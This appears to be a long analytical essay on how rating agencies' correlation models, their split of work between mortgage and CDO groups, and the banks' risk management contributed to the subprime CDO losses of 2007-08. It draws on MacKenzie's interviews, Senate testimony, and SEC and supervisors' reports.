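S&P first chose its correlation figure of 0.3 for companies. Until 2001, its CDO analysts used a rule of thumb for poorly diversified pools. If one industry made up more than 8 per cent of the pool, they lowered the rating of every debt in that industry. When they switched to a Gaussian copula, they set the correlation between two companies in the same industry at 0.3. An interviewee told MacKenzie that they chose 0.3 partly because it gave results similar to the old rule's. They then used the same figure for the correlation between two asset-backed securities of the same kind, such as two subprime mortgage securities. MacKenzie's sources disagree about whether S&P had estimated the figure for securities from data or carried it over from companies.

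Moody's ended up with nearly the same number, using 0.22 for a pair of subprime securities and adding 0.1 if they came from the same year. Fitch used 0.55, but its model started afresh each year, which weakened the effect, and by 2006 it rated only about 15 per cent of CDOs.

The choice of 0.3 suited the agencies' paying customers. One interviewee said that at 0.5 nobody could have made money building CDOs from BBB mortgage tranches. In the earlier example of loans with a 5 per cent default probability, raising the figure from 0.3 to 0.5 would shrink the top tranche from 48 to 22 per cent of the pool.

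But there is a good case that S&P did not choose 0.3 as a favour, because in 2001 it could seem cautious. MacKenzie cites an estimate by Parisi of only 0.06 for the correlation between losses on pairs of American mortgage pools from 1995 to 2002, years when house prices rose. ABS CDOs were also more varied then, with subprime mortgage securities making up only 30 to 40 per cent of a typical pool. The rest might depend on credit cards, car loans or aircraft leases. By 2004 the subprime share was commonly three-quarters or more, so the correlation figure for two securities of the same kind had come to matter most.

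Critics at the time attacked S&P for assuming no correlation between companies in different industries. MacKenzie found nobody who clearly foresaw how assuming a correlation of 0.3 would affect ABS CDOs, which is hard to reconcile with the later recollection that many in the market thought the figure far too low. Perhaps they said so only in private, or only once subprime securities had filled the pools.

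### Two groups, two steps

The CDO group at each agency took the mortgage group's ratings as given, which let the same diversification count twice. Pooling a hundred company bonds dilutes the risks peculiar to each company, such as a failed product or a fraud. The arranger of a mortgage security had usually already diversified it by spreading the loans across the United States, because the agencies penalised pools concentrated in one region. The risk that remained in its BBB tranche was mostly that house prices would fall nationwide, and combining the tranche with a hundred others exposed to the same risk removed very little of it. The mortgage group gave credit for the geographical spread, and then the CDO group gave credit again by assuming a modest correlation between the tranches.

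MacKenzie compared ABS CDOs with CDO-squareds, which were CDOs made from tranches of company-debt CDOs. Both had two layers, and the agencies earned fees for rating both. But one group was responsible for both layers of a CDO-squared, and its analysts merged all the underlying pools and modelled the companies directly. They counted diversification once, and noticed when the same company appeared in several pools. CDO-squareds were consequently less profitable to build, and their market never came near the size of the ABS CDO market. The comparison suggests that organisation mattered as well as fees, though it isn't a clean test, because merging lists of companies is far easier than merging the records of hundreds of thousands of home loans.

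The same division of responsibility affected the agency specialists who found a correlation of about 0.8 in 2006. Out of curiosity, they had applied Vasicek's model to pools of mortgages and worked out how often pairs of BBB tranches failed together. They never wrote up the result. ABS CDOs were not their responsibility at the time, and they knew that their method was simple.

### Building CDOs to pass the model

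Some arrangers used their copies of the agencies' CDO programs to design CDOs as well as to check finished designs. Two interviewees told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used optimisation programs to search for the highest-yielding pool that would still give a large enough AAA tranche. Another said that his firm had developed such software and sold it to investment banks.

Suppose two mortgage tranches are both rated BBB, but one pays 1.5 per cent a year above the benchmark interest rate and the other pays 2.5 per cent above it. An agency's model that starts from ratings treats them alike, so the program picks the higher-paying one. Yet that tranche probably pays more because buyers think it is riskier. After a hundred purchases like this, the CDO is full of the securities whose ratings are most likely to be too generous. Even if BBB ratings were right on average, they would be wrong for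 a pool selected this way.

*The role of ratings in the subprime mortgage crisis* (Rona-Tas and Hiss, 2010) calls this kind of problem reactivity and lists it, along with conflict of interest, among five causes of the ratings' failure. MacKenzie and Spears conclude that "creative, resourceful, well-informed" people caused the crisis by exploiting the role of models in deciding what investors could buy, and that the popular picture of users who believed any result a model produced is wrong. A year before the crisis, an interviewee had described the strategy as creating tranches with high ratings that pay significantly more than ordinary bonds with the same ratings.

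The exploitation may also have made the loans worse. By 2005 and 2006, CDOs were buying about 90 per cent of new BBB subprime tranches. One CDO manager told MacKenzie that his firm tried to avoid securities from Ameriquest, a lender whose lending standards it thought were low. But managers earned fees only if they completed the CDO, and BBB tranches were scarce, so even arrangers with a poor reputation found buyers. MacKenzie thinks it plausible that lending standards fell partly for this reason, but calls it a hypothesis.

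Arrangers and managers could do all this without having their own view of correlation. In February 2009 MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed ABS CDOs which correlation model it had used. He got a blank stare, because the firm had not used a correlation model.

### Who believed the AAA ratings

Some users of ratings did not believe them. Before the crisis, a rating agency employee told investors that an exotic type of CDO deserved only BBB, though another agency had rated it AAA. The investors agreed but still welcomed the AAA rating because it reduced the capital that regulators required them to hold.

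The best evidence that some traders really believed their models comes from those who lost enormous sums. In 2006 a group at Morgan Stanley correctly expected trouble in the mortgage market and bought insurance on $2 billion of BBB mortgage tranches. To cover the expensive premiums, the group sold insurance on at least $16 billion of AAA tranches of ABS CDOs between September 2006 and January 2007. Those CDOs consisted largely of BBB mortgage tranches like the ones the group was betting against. If the group was right and the BBB tranches failed together, the supposedly safe AAA tranches would fail too. Both failed, and the bank lost $9 billion.

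MacKenzie, who reconstructed the episode from an interview and a book by the journalist Michael Lewis, argues that a specialist in company CDOs would have seen the problem at once. A specialist of that kind elsewhere in the bank would not have been allowed to take so large a gamble on correlation. Merrill Lynch made the same mistake. The Morgan Stanley group offered to insure $2 billion of Merrill's AAA tranches for 0.28 per cent a year, but Merrill would pay only 0.24 per cent and turned down the insurance over a difference of $800,000 a year.

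First-day profit also played a part in the mortgage losses. UBS held $15 billion of AAA tranches of ABS CDOs and had bought insurance on them. In a typical trade, the tranche paid 0.25 per cent a year above the benchmark rate, the insurance cost 0.15 per cent and the bank's treasury charged 0.05 per cent for the use of its capital. The remaining 0.05 per cent came to about $7.5 million a year on $15 billion, a trivial sum for a bank of that size. But because the insurance seemed to remove the risk, UBS's controllers let the traders book all the future years' profit immediately. A risk manager at another bank told MacKenzie in April 2008 that people bought such insurance knowing that it was worthless, but also knowing that they would never need it, which suggests that they believed the AAA rating.

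### Who understood the models, and who decided

Salmon argues that the managers who made the big decisions "lacked the math skills" to understand the models but could understand a single correlation number. Statements from two experts support this. Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, said that investment banks regularly asked him to explain the copula, and that each time he warned them not to use it for valuation or risk management. Li told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2005 that very few people understood the essence of the model.

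The interviews support Salmon's point that the people who understood the model best did not make the decisions. O'Neil, in *Quants, Models, and the Blame Game*, agrees from her own experience as a quant. She writes that very few firms put their modellers in charge, and that modellers lose control of a model once it becomes useful. But she disagrees with Salmon about the managers. She thinks they understood the models fairly well, at least "well enough to see how it can be gamed", and had little interest in whether the models were right. She also admits that few modellers protested, partly because they were very well paid.

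Better mathematical training for managers would therefore have changed less than Salmon implies. In the derivatives departments, modellers who understood the Gaussian copula well kept using it because auditors, risk controllers and other banks did. For ABS CDOs, the relevant knowledge was split between two groups. Mortgage specialists knew that fraud was spreading and lending standards were slipping, while CDO specialists knew how much a AAA tranche depended on correlation. Seeing the danger required knowing both, and MacKenzie found few signs that anyone did. MacKenzie and Spears also reject Salmon's focus on Li, and put more weight on how the agencies divided the work and on their use of default records from good years.

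The evidence on ABS CDOs is weaker than the evidence on the derivatives departments, because the early interviews were about company debt. The interviewees' silence about ABS CDOs therefore proves little, though reports from mortgage industry conferences in 2006 and 2007 don't mention the danger either. MacKenzie found interviewees by asking earlier ones for introductions, so the interviews cannot show how common any opinion was. Lawsuits had made banks nervous, and some interviewees spoke with public relations staff in the room, while others slipped out to meet him in a café. Anonymity probably made them franker, but it prevents readers from checking whether someone who claims to have distrusted a model ever acted on that distrust.

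The interviews provide the weakest evidence on whether the rating agencies recognized the danger. Kai Gilkes, who worked at rating agencies for ten years, told Salmon that if the agencies had allowed for falling house prices, they "would have never rated a single mortgage-backed CDO". MacKenzie found no clear evidence that they had seen the danger of ABS CDOs and ignored it to earn fees, and he thinks routine can explain what they did. But most of his interviewees from the agencies were CDO specialists, who could tell him little about whether the mortgage groups had relaxed their standards. He notes that internal e-mails released by a US Senate subcommittee in April 2010 suggest pressure over market share and some private doubts about the ratings.

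## Testimony and internal records from the rating agencies

MacKenzie's sources inside the agencies knew little about the mortgage groups, but Frank Raiter headed residential mortgage ratings at S&P from 1995 until he retired in April 2005. He later testified to a US Senate subcommittee, under subpoena and under oath. His written statement, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), describes a better mortgage model that S&P worked on for years and, as far as he knew, never used.

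### The model based on 2.8 million loans

When Raiter joined S&P, its mortgage model used a set of rules to score each loan, and the company had no payment records for individual loans. S&P built the statistical model it introduced in 1996 from customers' records of about 250,000 loans. A version based on about 650,000 loans followed in late 2002 or early 2003. By then Raiter's group had collected records of about 2.8 million loans for the next version. These records were the first to include many of the newer kinds of loan, such as those with a low starting rate that later rose. In early 2004, a preliminary formula fitted to them suggested that the model in use underestimated the risk of some subprime loans and some Alt-A loans, which often required little proof of income.

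The people who knew S&P's mortgage model best thought it too lenient, but the company kept using it without adjustment until March 2005. At the hearing, which the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published as *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), Raiter said he understood that the adjustment included "magic numbers", multipliers that analysts applied to the model's output when they had too little data for a proper revision. He believed that a consultant delivered the full new version in September 2006 and that S&P's tests found it more accurate than the old one, but he had left by then and had no direct knowledge.

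Raiter had asked for money in the 2003, 2004 and 2005 budgets to develop the new version. Management refused each time without giving a reason. The group could have afforded it, since its revenue grew tenfold between 1995 and 2005, while the number of ratings grew five- or sixfold and the staff by much less. But by 2004 the group already had between 92 and 96 per cent of the market, so a more accurate model could bring in hardly any new business. If the new model required thicker cushions beneath the AAA tranches, arrangers would earn less from each deal and might go to another agency. Raiter thinks management first refused the money to keep profits high, and that the effect on market share mattered more later.

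An internal email from March 2005 supports part of his account. Frank Parisi, who worked on the models, wrote to S&P's mortgage managers that they could have released the new version months earlier if they had not had to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share". Susan Barnes, who led S&P's mortgage ratings from 2005 to 2008, told the senators that this was Parisi's interpretation, but conceded that market share was a factor to consider at the time.

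According to the same exchange, the staff had known for some time that the cushions were too thin beneath subprime tranches rated BB and B, and beneath Alt-A tranches rated BBB, BB and B. All of these ratings except BBB are below investment grade. The email is good evidence that S&P delayed a correction it knew was needed, but it does not show that the analysts thought the AAA ratings were wrong.

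Raiter believes that if S&P had used the new version from late 2004 or early 2005, deals based on the worst loans would have become unprofitable, and lenders might have stopped making such loans. This is doubtful, because arrangers could have turned to Moody's and Fitch, and even the larger set of records contained no nationwide fall in house prices. Barnes said that when S&P set its assumptions, it had not anticipated how far the housing market would collapse. She and Raiter could both be right, because a model can underestimate both the risk of particular loans and the risk of a general collapse.

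### Why old ratings stayed in place

When an agency tightened a model, it usually applied the new version only to new securities. In July 2006 S&P began requiring 40 per cent more protection for BBB subprime tranches. In the earlier example, $4 million of a $100 million pool took losses before the BBB tranche did. The new rule would have raised that to $5.6 million. But a security that S&P had rated a month earlier with $4 million of protection could keep its BBB, so the same grade now meant two different levels of safety.

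A separate surveillance group at S&P monitored securities after their sale. Raiter says the group's manager refused to use the rating model, and that upper management opposed rerating old securities because it would make ratings more volatile and might cost revenue. Peter D'Erchia, who ran surveillance for structured securities, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that his group used the actual payment records of each pool, and that a second method was a check on the first. He answered "Traditionally, no" when asked whether S&P retested old deals after making its mortgage model stricter.

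D'Erchia's argument is reasonable for a pool with several years of payments but weaker for a new one, because his group looked for at least 12 months of data and generally waited for losses, which come well after the first missed payments. S&P did not stop waiting for losses until February 2007. Analysts could have rerun a corrected model on a new pool immediately.

CDOs raised the same problem. In June 2005 an S&P employee wrote that the main question about a new version of CDO Evaluator was what to do with the CDOs S&P had already rated. By the end of the year the staff were planning tolerance bands that would let an old rating stand if the two versions gave similar enough results. A colleague wrote in February 2006 that the bands had provided some "cushion" against rating changes caused only by the new model, but had also confused people because S&P was not open about them. Carl Levin,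 the subcommittee's chairman, concluded that S&P had delayed because it expected downgrades that would disrupt its business, which the emails support but do not prove.

Some reasons were more innocent. Eric Kolchinsky, who ran the part of Moody's that rated subprime CDOs for most of 2007, explained that some CDO contracts had a particular Moody's model built into their rules, so Moody's could not order the managers to switch. Moody's could still have run the new model on the same portfolio itself, but it did not. After a change of method, Moody's reviewed only selected ratings because it lacked the resources to do more, according to notes from a credit committee in March 2008.

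Out-of-date ratings did further damage because the CDO groups relied on the mortgage groups' ratings without reassessing them. In September 2007 Kolchinsky learned that Moody's was about to downgrade the 2006 subprime securities severely, but the mortgage group needed time to work out the new ratings. Banks were meanwhile pressing him to finish rating CDOs that contained such securities, using the old grades. He thought that doing so would be securities fraud. By his account his manager would not act, so he went to someone more senior, and on 21 September Moody's announced a procedure for lowering the old grades when it rated new CDOs. The next month it downgraded more than $33 billion of subprime securities. Kolchinsky lost his post in late October and received a smaller job with lower pay, which he believes was punishment.

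### Loan data that the agencies did not check

An arranger asking for a rating sent S&P a file listing perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 loans, with 85 or more facts about each. The model rejected entries that did not fit S&P's criteria, but nobody at the company checked whether the entries were true. According to Raiter, S&P discouraged its analysts from even using the term "due diligence", for fear of being held liable. It relied instead on warranties, in which a deal's sponsors promised to buy back any loan with incorrect data.

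A warranty is worth little if the company behind it fails. Raiter's group therefore asked S&P's corporate analysts to help score the companies that gave the warranties, including Countrywide, Washington Mutual and Lehman Brothers. The analysts agreed that this would improve the ratings but said they had nobody to spare.

Barnes defended the practice as a division of labour in which lenders verified what borrowers told them, arrangers checked the loans, and S&P relied on both. No regulation required the agencies to do more. But Arturo Cifuentes, who worked at Moody's from 1996 to 1999, told the senators that an agency could take a random sample of the loans and compare it with the banker's description. His CDO group had often done this with other kinds of asset. If a tenth of the loans in a large pool have false data, a checker who can recognise false entries will find at least one in a random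 sample of 50 about 199 times in 200. Checking incomes would have been difficult because, as Raiter explained, federal credit-reporting law kept the agencies from collecting them.

Even accurate loan data could come to indicate a different level of risk. In the late 1990s lenders let some borrowers state their income without proof, but these were mostly doctors, lawyers and self-employed people with excellent credit, and few defaulted. By 2004 and 2005 lenders were offering such loans to people with much lower credit scores, and there were signs that brokers were influencing the incomes borrowers stated. Kolchinsky gave the example of a plumber who works off the books and whose loan officer knows him. A model trained on such cases can treat loans with unproven incomes as fairly safe, and then underestimate the risk of lending to borrowers whom no loan officer knows.

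In January 2007 an S&P analyst was rating a Goldman Sachs security backed by loans from Fremont, a subprime lender. The analyst noted that Fremont's loans were doing badly and asked whether they needed special treatment. One senior colleague said no, and another said that with current credit scores the analyst was "good to go". A month earlier, someone at Moody's had plotted late payments by lender and remarked on how far Fremont stood out. Both agencies still gave AAA ratings to five tranches backed by Fremont loans that spring. The agencies had begun downgrading the tranches by October, and all five were below investment grade by the time of the hearing.

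Barnes replied that S&P's model already drew on the records of many lenders, and that a security can contain poor loans if its cushion against losses is large enough. After repeated questions, she agreed that Fremont's record should have been relevant. The Fremont rating closely fits the definition of overreliance, because the analyst had evidence that the model might be wrong about these loans and the senior staff told the analyst to follow it anyway.

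### What the SEC's examiners found

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, gained the power to examine rating agencies under a 2006 law. In August 2007 its staff began examining S&P, Moody's and Fitch, reviewing work the agencies had done since January 2004. The SEC announced the results on 8 July 2008 (SEC 2008) and later described them in more detail to the Senate (SEC 2009).

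None of the three agencies had comprehensive written procedures for rating mortgage securities and CDOs. They also did not appear to have specific procedures for finding and correcting errors in their models. Records did not always name the committee members who had decided a rating. One agency could not produce any documents on its surveillance. Another examined its mortgage and CDO groups with a one-page checklist of whether the files were complete. At one agency, management did not formally validate CDO models before releasing them for general use.

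The examiners also found overrides, which are changes people made to a model's output, with no record of the reasons. They objected to the lack of records, not to the overrides themselves. An analyst might override a model to allow for a lender like Fremont or to please a client, and without a written reason an outsider cannot tell which. In February 2009 the SEC began requiring agencies to record why a final rating differed materially from the model's. Measuring how much overrides had changed ratings before then would require statistics.

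These findings cover all three agencies and come from SEC staff who could request whole files, so they are harder to dismiss than a few emails. But the SEC did not say publicly which agency had which fault, and it had a stake in who was blamed. Raiter listed the lack of oversight by the SEC and other regulators first among the causes of the failure. The SEC had given the agencies their official status without setting any standard for their ratings. When it published the findings, the SEC announced that all three agencies had agreed to make changes.

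### How the Senate chose the emails

The final report of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), attributes the inaccurate ratings to the drive for market share, pressure from investment banks, inaccurate models and a lack of resources. It adds that rules confining some investors to investment-grade securities encouraged everyone involved to seek high ratings. Over more than two years, the subcommittee conducted more than 150 interviews and depositions and collected tens of millions of pages of documents. The exhibit book for its 2010 hearing contains about a hundred exhibits, most of them sorted under headings such as competitive pressures and chronic resource shortages, with short extracts compiled into charts.

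The best-known exhibits come from S&P. In an April 2007 instant message, an employee wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". In December 2006, another hoped that everyone would be "wealthy and retired" before the "house of cards" of CDOs fell. These messages show that some employees had a low opinion of the work. They don't show how many shared it, because the investigators were looking for failings rather than sampling messages at random.

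One exhibit, as first prepared for the hearing, was misleading because it left out part of an exchange. In June 2007 a Merrill Lynch banker accepted Moody's revised fee on the understanding that the two sides would look for "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". The exhibit omitted Moody's reply that its analysis did not depend on the fee. The subcommittee received the longer version the day before the hearing, and Levin added it to the record and read out the correction. Some exhibits also show employees resisting commercial pressure. In June 2005 an S&P employee called changing the criteria to win a deal "a bad idea" that put the whole company at risk.

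The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations released its report in the names of both its Democratic chairman, Carl Levin, and its senior Republican, Tom Coburn, so party politics probably did not determine the selection of evidence.

### Staff, incentives, managers and clients

The documents best support the claim that the agencies had too few staff, especially for surveillance. In December 2006 S&P employees counted nearly 1,000 deals whose data were more than a month out of date. In February 2007 an employee wrote, "We do not have the resources to support what we are doing now." D'Erchia replied that the surveillance team for mortgage securities had grown by 75 per cent from the start of 2003 through 2006, faster than the number of securities it monitored. Both accounts can be true if the team was too small to begin with, or if each security needed more work as its loans went bad.

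The evidence on the staff who produced new ratings is more mixed. The SEC found that at two agencies the number of CDO staff had not kept up with the number of deals. But the trade article *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS* reports that staffing for residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS) did increase as the market grew. This is hard to reconcile with Raiter's description of his own mortgage group at S&P, although he compared 2005 with 1995 and the SEC looked at growth from 2002. His account is the main evidence on that group's staffing. At Moody's, an employee discussing the mortgage model in January 2006 expected to be "short-staffed for yet another year".

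It is plausible that accuracy brought the agencies little reward, but this is an inference. Documents confirm the high market shares, and a client that needs a rating from nearly every agency has little reason to pay more for a better one. Richard Michalek, a lawyer who analysed CDOs at Moody's until 2007, made the most direct statement. He testified that Brian Clarkson, a senior executive, told him that Moody's could produce perfect ratings but would then not be hired for the deals. Michalek was recalling a private conversation in which his own job was at stake, and Clarkson did not testify at the hearing.

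The claim that managers were cut off from analysts also rests largely on the accounts of former employees. Raiter said that he and his colleagues never learned how senior managers decided budgets. Several group heads wanted to tie staffing to the workload, so they asked S&P's chief criteria officer how many ratings an analyst could handle properly in a month. They never received an answer. According to Raiter, when the volume doubled and nobody resigned, management took it as a sign that the staff had previously had spare time.

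At Moody's, by contrast, Clarkson and the general counsel joined the calls when a rating led to a legal dispute over a deal of perhaps $250 million, and Michalek inferred that they must have heard about bigger problems too. Managers at Moody's also communicated poorly with their staff. In October 2006 an analyst there complained that nobody had told the staff about a change in method that managers later expected them to follow.

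Internal emails connect lost business directly to rating criteria. In May 2004 an S&P employee reported losing a huge mortgage deal to Moody's because of rating criteria and warned that future deals could be affected. That August another employee wrote about meeting to discuss adjusting the criteria for CDOs of real estate assets "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". In April 2006 a Moody's analyst preferred to keep the figures a committee had already agreed on, since a large change "would be hard to explain to Bear" (the investment bank Bear Stearns). These emails show that commercial concerns entered discussions of criteria, but not how often they changed the outcome.

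Yuri Yoshizawa, who led the CDO group at Moody's, denied feeling any pressure to win deals at the expense of credit quality. In synthetic CDOs, which hold credit default swaps instead of bonds, her group's market share had been only 20 to 30 per cent, and nobody had told her to increase it. But her superiors expected her to know why Moody's had missed a deal. In October 2007, the month of the big downgrades, a business analyst told her that the CDO group's share had dropped from over 98 per cent to 94 and asked whether there was "any reason for concern". She passed the question on to Kolchinsky. Kolchinsky said managers understood they could lose their jobs if they lost market share, though to his knowledge senior management had never explicitly forced anyone to lower standards. An unspoken threat of this kind leaves few documents, so the evidence for it is mostly his testimony.

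Banks could also put pressure on individual analysts. Michalek testified that several had asked Moody's not to assign him to their deals, in some cases just because he asked too many questions. Yoshizawa could not remember removing anyone from a deal because a bank had complained. Under questioning, she agreed that after an especially hostile deal she sometimes assigned the bank's next one to someone else, to protect the analyst from abuse. Whatever her motive, this meant a bank could avoid a demanding analyst on its next deal by being hostile.

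Raiter thought his group was partly protected from this sort of pressure because S&P distributed its mortgage model to the banks. If Bear Stearns and Goldman Sachs ran the same loans, they got the same answer, and either would have noticed if S&P gave the other a better one. This made it harder for S&P to favour one bank over another, but all of them could still benefit when S&P kept using a model that was too lenient.

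## Supervisors' reviews of the banks that lost most and least

The large banks all saw the same credit ratings, yet some lost tens of billions of dollars on mortgage securities while others lost little. In autumn 2007, seven supervisory agencies from France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States began to investigate why. They published their findings in March 2008 in the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence*.

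### Eleven firms compared

The group sent a long questionnaire to eleven of the largest banks and securities firms, which competed in the same markets but had fared differently. In November 2007 the supervisors met the firms' senior managers, and in February 2008 they discussed their conclusions with the industry, including five other firms. The supervisors did not name the eleven firms in the published comparison.

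Most of the losses came from the super-senior tranches of ABS CDOs, which rank above the other AAA tranches. Some firms had decided to keep large amounts of these tranches without understanding the risks.

At the firms that did better, managers doubted the agencies' ratings of complex securities and had hired people who could assess the underlying assets. A few had their own models for valuing super-senior tranches before the third quarter of 2007, which gave them time to sell or to buy protection. When there was little trading, some made a trading desk sell part of a position to see what price it would fetch. They also watched for disputes with trading partners over the value of collateral, since a partner who values the same security lower may have a good reason.

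The firms that did worse kept valuing super-senior tranches at or near face value even as the underlying mortgages visibly deteriorated. They generally had no suitable valuation model and relied on rating agencies and pricing services. The supervisors found this odd because the same firms had sophisticated ways of assessing credit in their other businesses. The firms that lost least did more of their own modelling to value these tranches than those that lost most.

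The better firms also shared information more widely. Some asked their consumer lending staff how many borrowers were defaulting and used the answers to decide how many mortgage securities the CDO business should hold. At other firms, some managers knew that lending standards were slipping while their colleagues kept buying the loans. Senior managers at nearly every firm were discussing the danger by the first half of 2007, but at some firms they had been warned in summer 2006, when protection against losses was still cheap.

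Most of the firms used value at risk as a key measure, so its use did not separate good performers from bad. The better firms combined it with daily profits and losses, the face value of their holdings, and stress tests, which estimate losses in a specified bad scenario. They could also quickly change assumptions such as correlation. The Senior Supervisors Group describes the weaker firms' approach as "mechanical" because managers accepted the main system's estimates without checking them against other tools or their own judgement.

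Most firms told the supervisors that their value-at-risk systems had generally worked as expected. Yet they reported between two and sixteen days in the third quarter of 2007 on which losses exceeded the estimate. With an accurate model at 99 per cent confidence, two or more such days would occur in about one quarter out of eight, and sixteen would almost never occur. When firms recalculated value at risk with newer market data, most figures rose by 30 to 80 per cent.

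Super-senior tranches were a particular problem because they had hardly any price history. Some firms instead used the past price movements of AAA corporate bonds, which had been small. But unlike a corporate bond with the same rating, a tranche protected by a cushion becomes more sensitive to further defaults as losses use up the cushion, so its price can fall faster and faster.

The comparison only partly supports the popular account that people believed their models. Some firms did not recognise the risks in time, but others recognised and accepted them. The formal independence of risk managers also explains less than one might expect. No firm cited it as a problem, but risk managers at the firms with greater difficulties had less contact with the people running the business.

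### UBS

UBS wrote down $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, far more than most of its competitors. Its supervisor, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, examined the causes in *Subprime Crisis* (2008). The report draws on UBS's own inquiry, the commission's questions and its discussions with those responsible.

UBS's directors wanted its investment bank to overtake its direct competitors and become a market leader, but they also wanted to take little risk. They repeatedly refused requests for higher risk limits and turned down loans for company takeovers. After losing heavily on Swiss commercial mortgages in the 1990s, UBS strictly preferred securities that it thought it could easily sell. AAA mortgage securities allowed rapid growth at apparently low risk.

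UBS's CDO desk built CDOs to sell to investors, but few investors wanted the super-senior tranches because they paid so little interest. UBS kept these tranches, and by the start of the crisis it held about $50 billion of them. The tranches could still earn UBS a small margin because it could borrow cheaply and lent to all its divisions on the same favourable terms, whatever they did with the money. The margin was so small that only a very large holding would produce a worthwhile profit, and UBS had no firm limit on the size of its balance sheet until mid-2007.

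UBS treated these positions as neutral for value at risk because they were rated AAA. They therefore did not appear in key risk reports, and a limit on value at risk could not stop the desk from buying more. Most business lines also had no limit on face value. UBS had based its value at risk and stress tests on five years of relatively good growth, according to the trade article *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, which summarises the bank's account to its shareholders.

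The hedges made the positions even harder to see. In some trades UBS bought protection against only the first 2 to 4 per cent of losses, but its reports to senior managers left out the whole position. UBS eventually wrote down its $50 billion of super-senior tranches by $21.7 billion, or about 43 per cent. At that rate, a $1 billion position with protection on the first 3 per cent would lose about $430 million. The protection would cover $30 million and the bank would bear the remaining $400 million or so, on a position missing from the reports to senior managers.

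In other trades, UBS insured a whole tranche with specialist bond insurers, known as monolines, and could book the profit immediately. It relied mainly on its own ratings of these insurers. Nobody allowed for an insurer becoming more likely to fail when the CDOs it had insured lost value, which was also when UBS would most need the insurance.

Risk controllers and research analysts at UBS were in a position to challenge the business. The controllers approved the CDO transactions one at a time and late in the process. For some hedges, approval began only after the bank had acquired the tranches. Traders pressed for quick decisions, and the controllers tended to check as quickly and as little as possible. UBS considered harsher assumptions for its risk simulations but discarded them as unrealistic. Its research analysts were publishing warnings about subprime loans, including a presentation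 to investors called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", but even they didn't expect AAA securities to be affected.

UBS's internal auditors came closest to identifying the danger. They told a risk committee that losses can suddenly wipe out the lower tranches of a CDO, a warning prompted by losses at Dillon Read Capital Management, an investment unit that UBS had set up and later closed. The committee asked for a closer review of the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

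The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that UBS managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks solely to earn bonuses, or that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. In spring 2007, the managers kept more super-senior tranches and considered asking for higher limits, and in a paper dated May 2007 they still expected considerable growth. This is the Commission's best evidence, because it is a stronger sign of what the managers really believed than anything people said after the losses. But a bonus can affect how hard people look for problems even when it isn't their only motive, and UBS itself acknowledged that its pay rewarded short-term profits over avoiding risk.

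The commission also had reason to be lenient because supervisors, as it admitted, had missed the danger too. It wrote that no one could have foreseen the practical consequences of the crisis, but noted that some competitors had begun cutting back in the third quarter of 2006. It concluded that UBS had violated the requirement of proper business conduct, but took no action against the bank's current leaders.

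### AIG and Goldman Sachs

AIG's main CDO model covered only part of the risk the company needed to assess. AIG's Financial Products unit sold credit default swaps on almost $80 billion of super-senior tranches, mostly of ABS CDOs. The finance professor Gary Gorton built the model, which estimated how likely the underlying securities were to default on a scale that would cost AIG money. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up in 2009, reported that AIG relied on the model to conclude with 99.85 per cent confidence that the tranches would suffer no real economic losses, even in a recession as bad as the worst since the Second World War.

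Many of the contracts also required AIG to post cash collateral if the tranches lost market value or if agencies downgraded AIG. A tranche can lose half its market value long before anyone misses a payment on it. The model covered defaults but not this risk, so it would not have warned of the collateral calls even if it had been perfectly accurate. AIG's Financial Products unit stopped selling new contracts on subprime CDOs in early 2006 because of concern about lending standards, but it kept the old ones. In July 2007 Goldman Sachs demanded about $1.8 billion in collateral. AIG's chief executive, finance chief and chief risk officer told the Commission that they had not known about the collateral terms until the demands arrived, though people in the Financial Products unit had. In September 2008 AIG ran out of cash, partly because of losses in a separate business that lent out securities,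 and the Federal Reserve rescued it with an initial loan of $85 billion.

Goldman Sachs is the usual example of a bank that acted in time. In December 2006 its mortgage business lost money for about ten days in a row. The losses were small, but the finance chief, David Viniar, met with traders and risk managers to review the positions, and the bank decided to reduce its exposure. Goldman recorded the market value of its positions every day, so it quickly saw losses that a bank keeping its tranches at face value would have missed.

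It is less clear how much of Goldman's success came from risk management. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in its 2011 report that Goldman did much more than reduce its exposure in 2007. It bet heavily on a fall in the mortgage market, and one trading desk made about $3.7 billion. Goldman denied making a massive bet against housing and said it lost about $1.2 billion on residential mortgages across 2007 and 2008. Goldman's escape also depended on the rescue of AIG, after which it received about $12.9 billion that AIG owed it in collateral and other payments. The market could also have recovered after the ten days of losses, and Goldman's decision to reduce its exposure would then have looked too cautious.

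### Judging firms after the outcome

When the supervisors asked about risk management, both they and the managers who answered already knew which firms had lost the most. People at a firm that did well may remember an ordinary argument as robust dialogue. Eleven firms are also too few to separate the effects of valuation, communication and the use of several risk measures, because firms that were good at one tended to be good at the others.

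The ranking was also provisional, as the Senior Supervisors Group called its work an interim assessment and covered performance only until the end of 2007. Ten days after it was published, the investment bank Bear Stearns had to agree to a rescue takeover because it could no longer fund itself. The group's follow-up report, *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), concentrates on funding and on liquidity, which is the ability to pay debts as they fall due. A firm that valued its CDOs well could therefore still fail in 2008 if it lost its funding.

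The members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission disagreed about how much this mattered. In January 2011, the six appointed by Democrats concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that failures of corporate governance and risk management were a key cause. They wrote that banks and rating agencies had embraced mathematical models as reliable predictors of risk, "replacing judgment in too many instances".

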